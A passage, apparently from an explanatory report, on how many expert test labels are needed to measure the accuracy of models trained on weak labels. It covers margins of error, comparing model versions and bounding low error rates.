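| Margin of error | Expert labels alone | With a typical good judge | With a judge at the twofold limit | Complementary labels alone |
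|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 160 | 120 | 860 |
| 3 points | 680 | 460 | 340 | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 1,540 | 1,020 | 770 | 5,400 |
| 1 point | 6,150 | 4,100 | 3,070 | 21,500 |

A model trained on a million weak labels needs no more test labels than one trained on a thousand, but the number needed grows with the number of groups the developer wants to measure separately. For example, a five-point margin of error for patients with a chest drain and for those without one requires about 250 test labels in each group.

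To find out which of two versions of a model is more accurate, experts need to label only the questions on which the versions disagree. When both give the same answer, the correct label can't change which one is ahead. If a new version corrects the old one's answer on 10% of yes-or-no questions but gets wrong another 5% that the old one got right, a test needs about 460 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Experts would have to label only about 70 of them. This comparison doesn't show whether either version is good enough to use.

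Showing that a model rarely makes errors takes many expert labels, and those labels must be very accurate. If experts check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 1%. But if the experts misjudge 1% of the answers, even a perfect model will appear to make about three mistakes. A panel can correct for this by re-examining the apparent mistakes, as long as it also re-examines a random sample of the answers that passed.

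In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, where a correct label cost $1, raising the training budget from $257 to $1,025 increased accuracy from 77% to 82%. Spending the extra $768 on test labels instead would measure the model's accuracy to within about three points. The first 250 test labels are hard to do without, because they reduce the margin of error to five points and can reveal that a model has learned its labellers' mistakes. The next 1,300 reduce the margin only to two points, so a developer who doesn't need that precision would probably do better to train on them.
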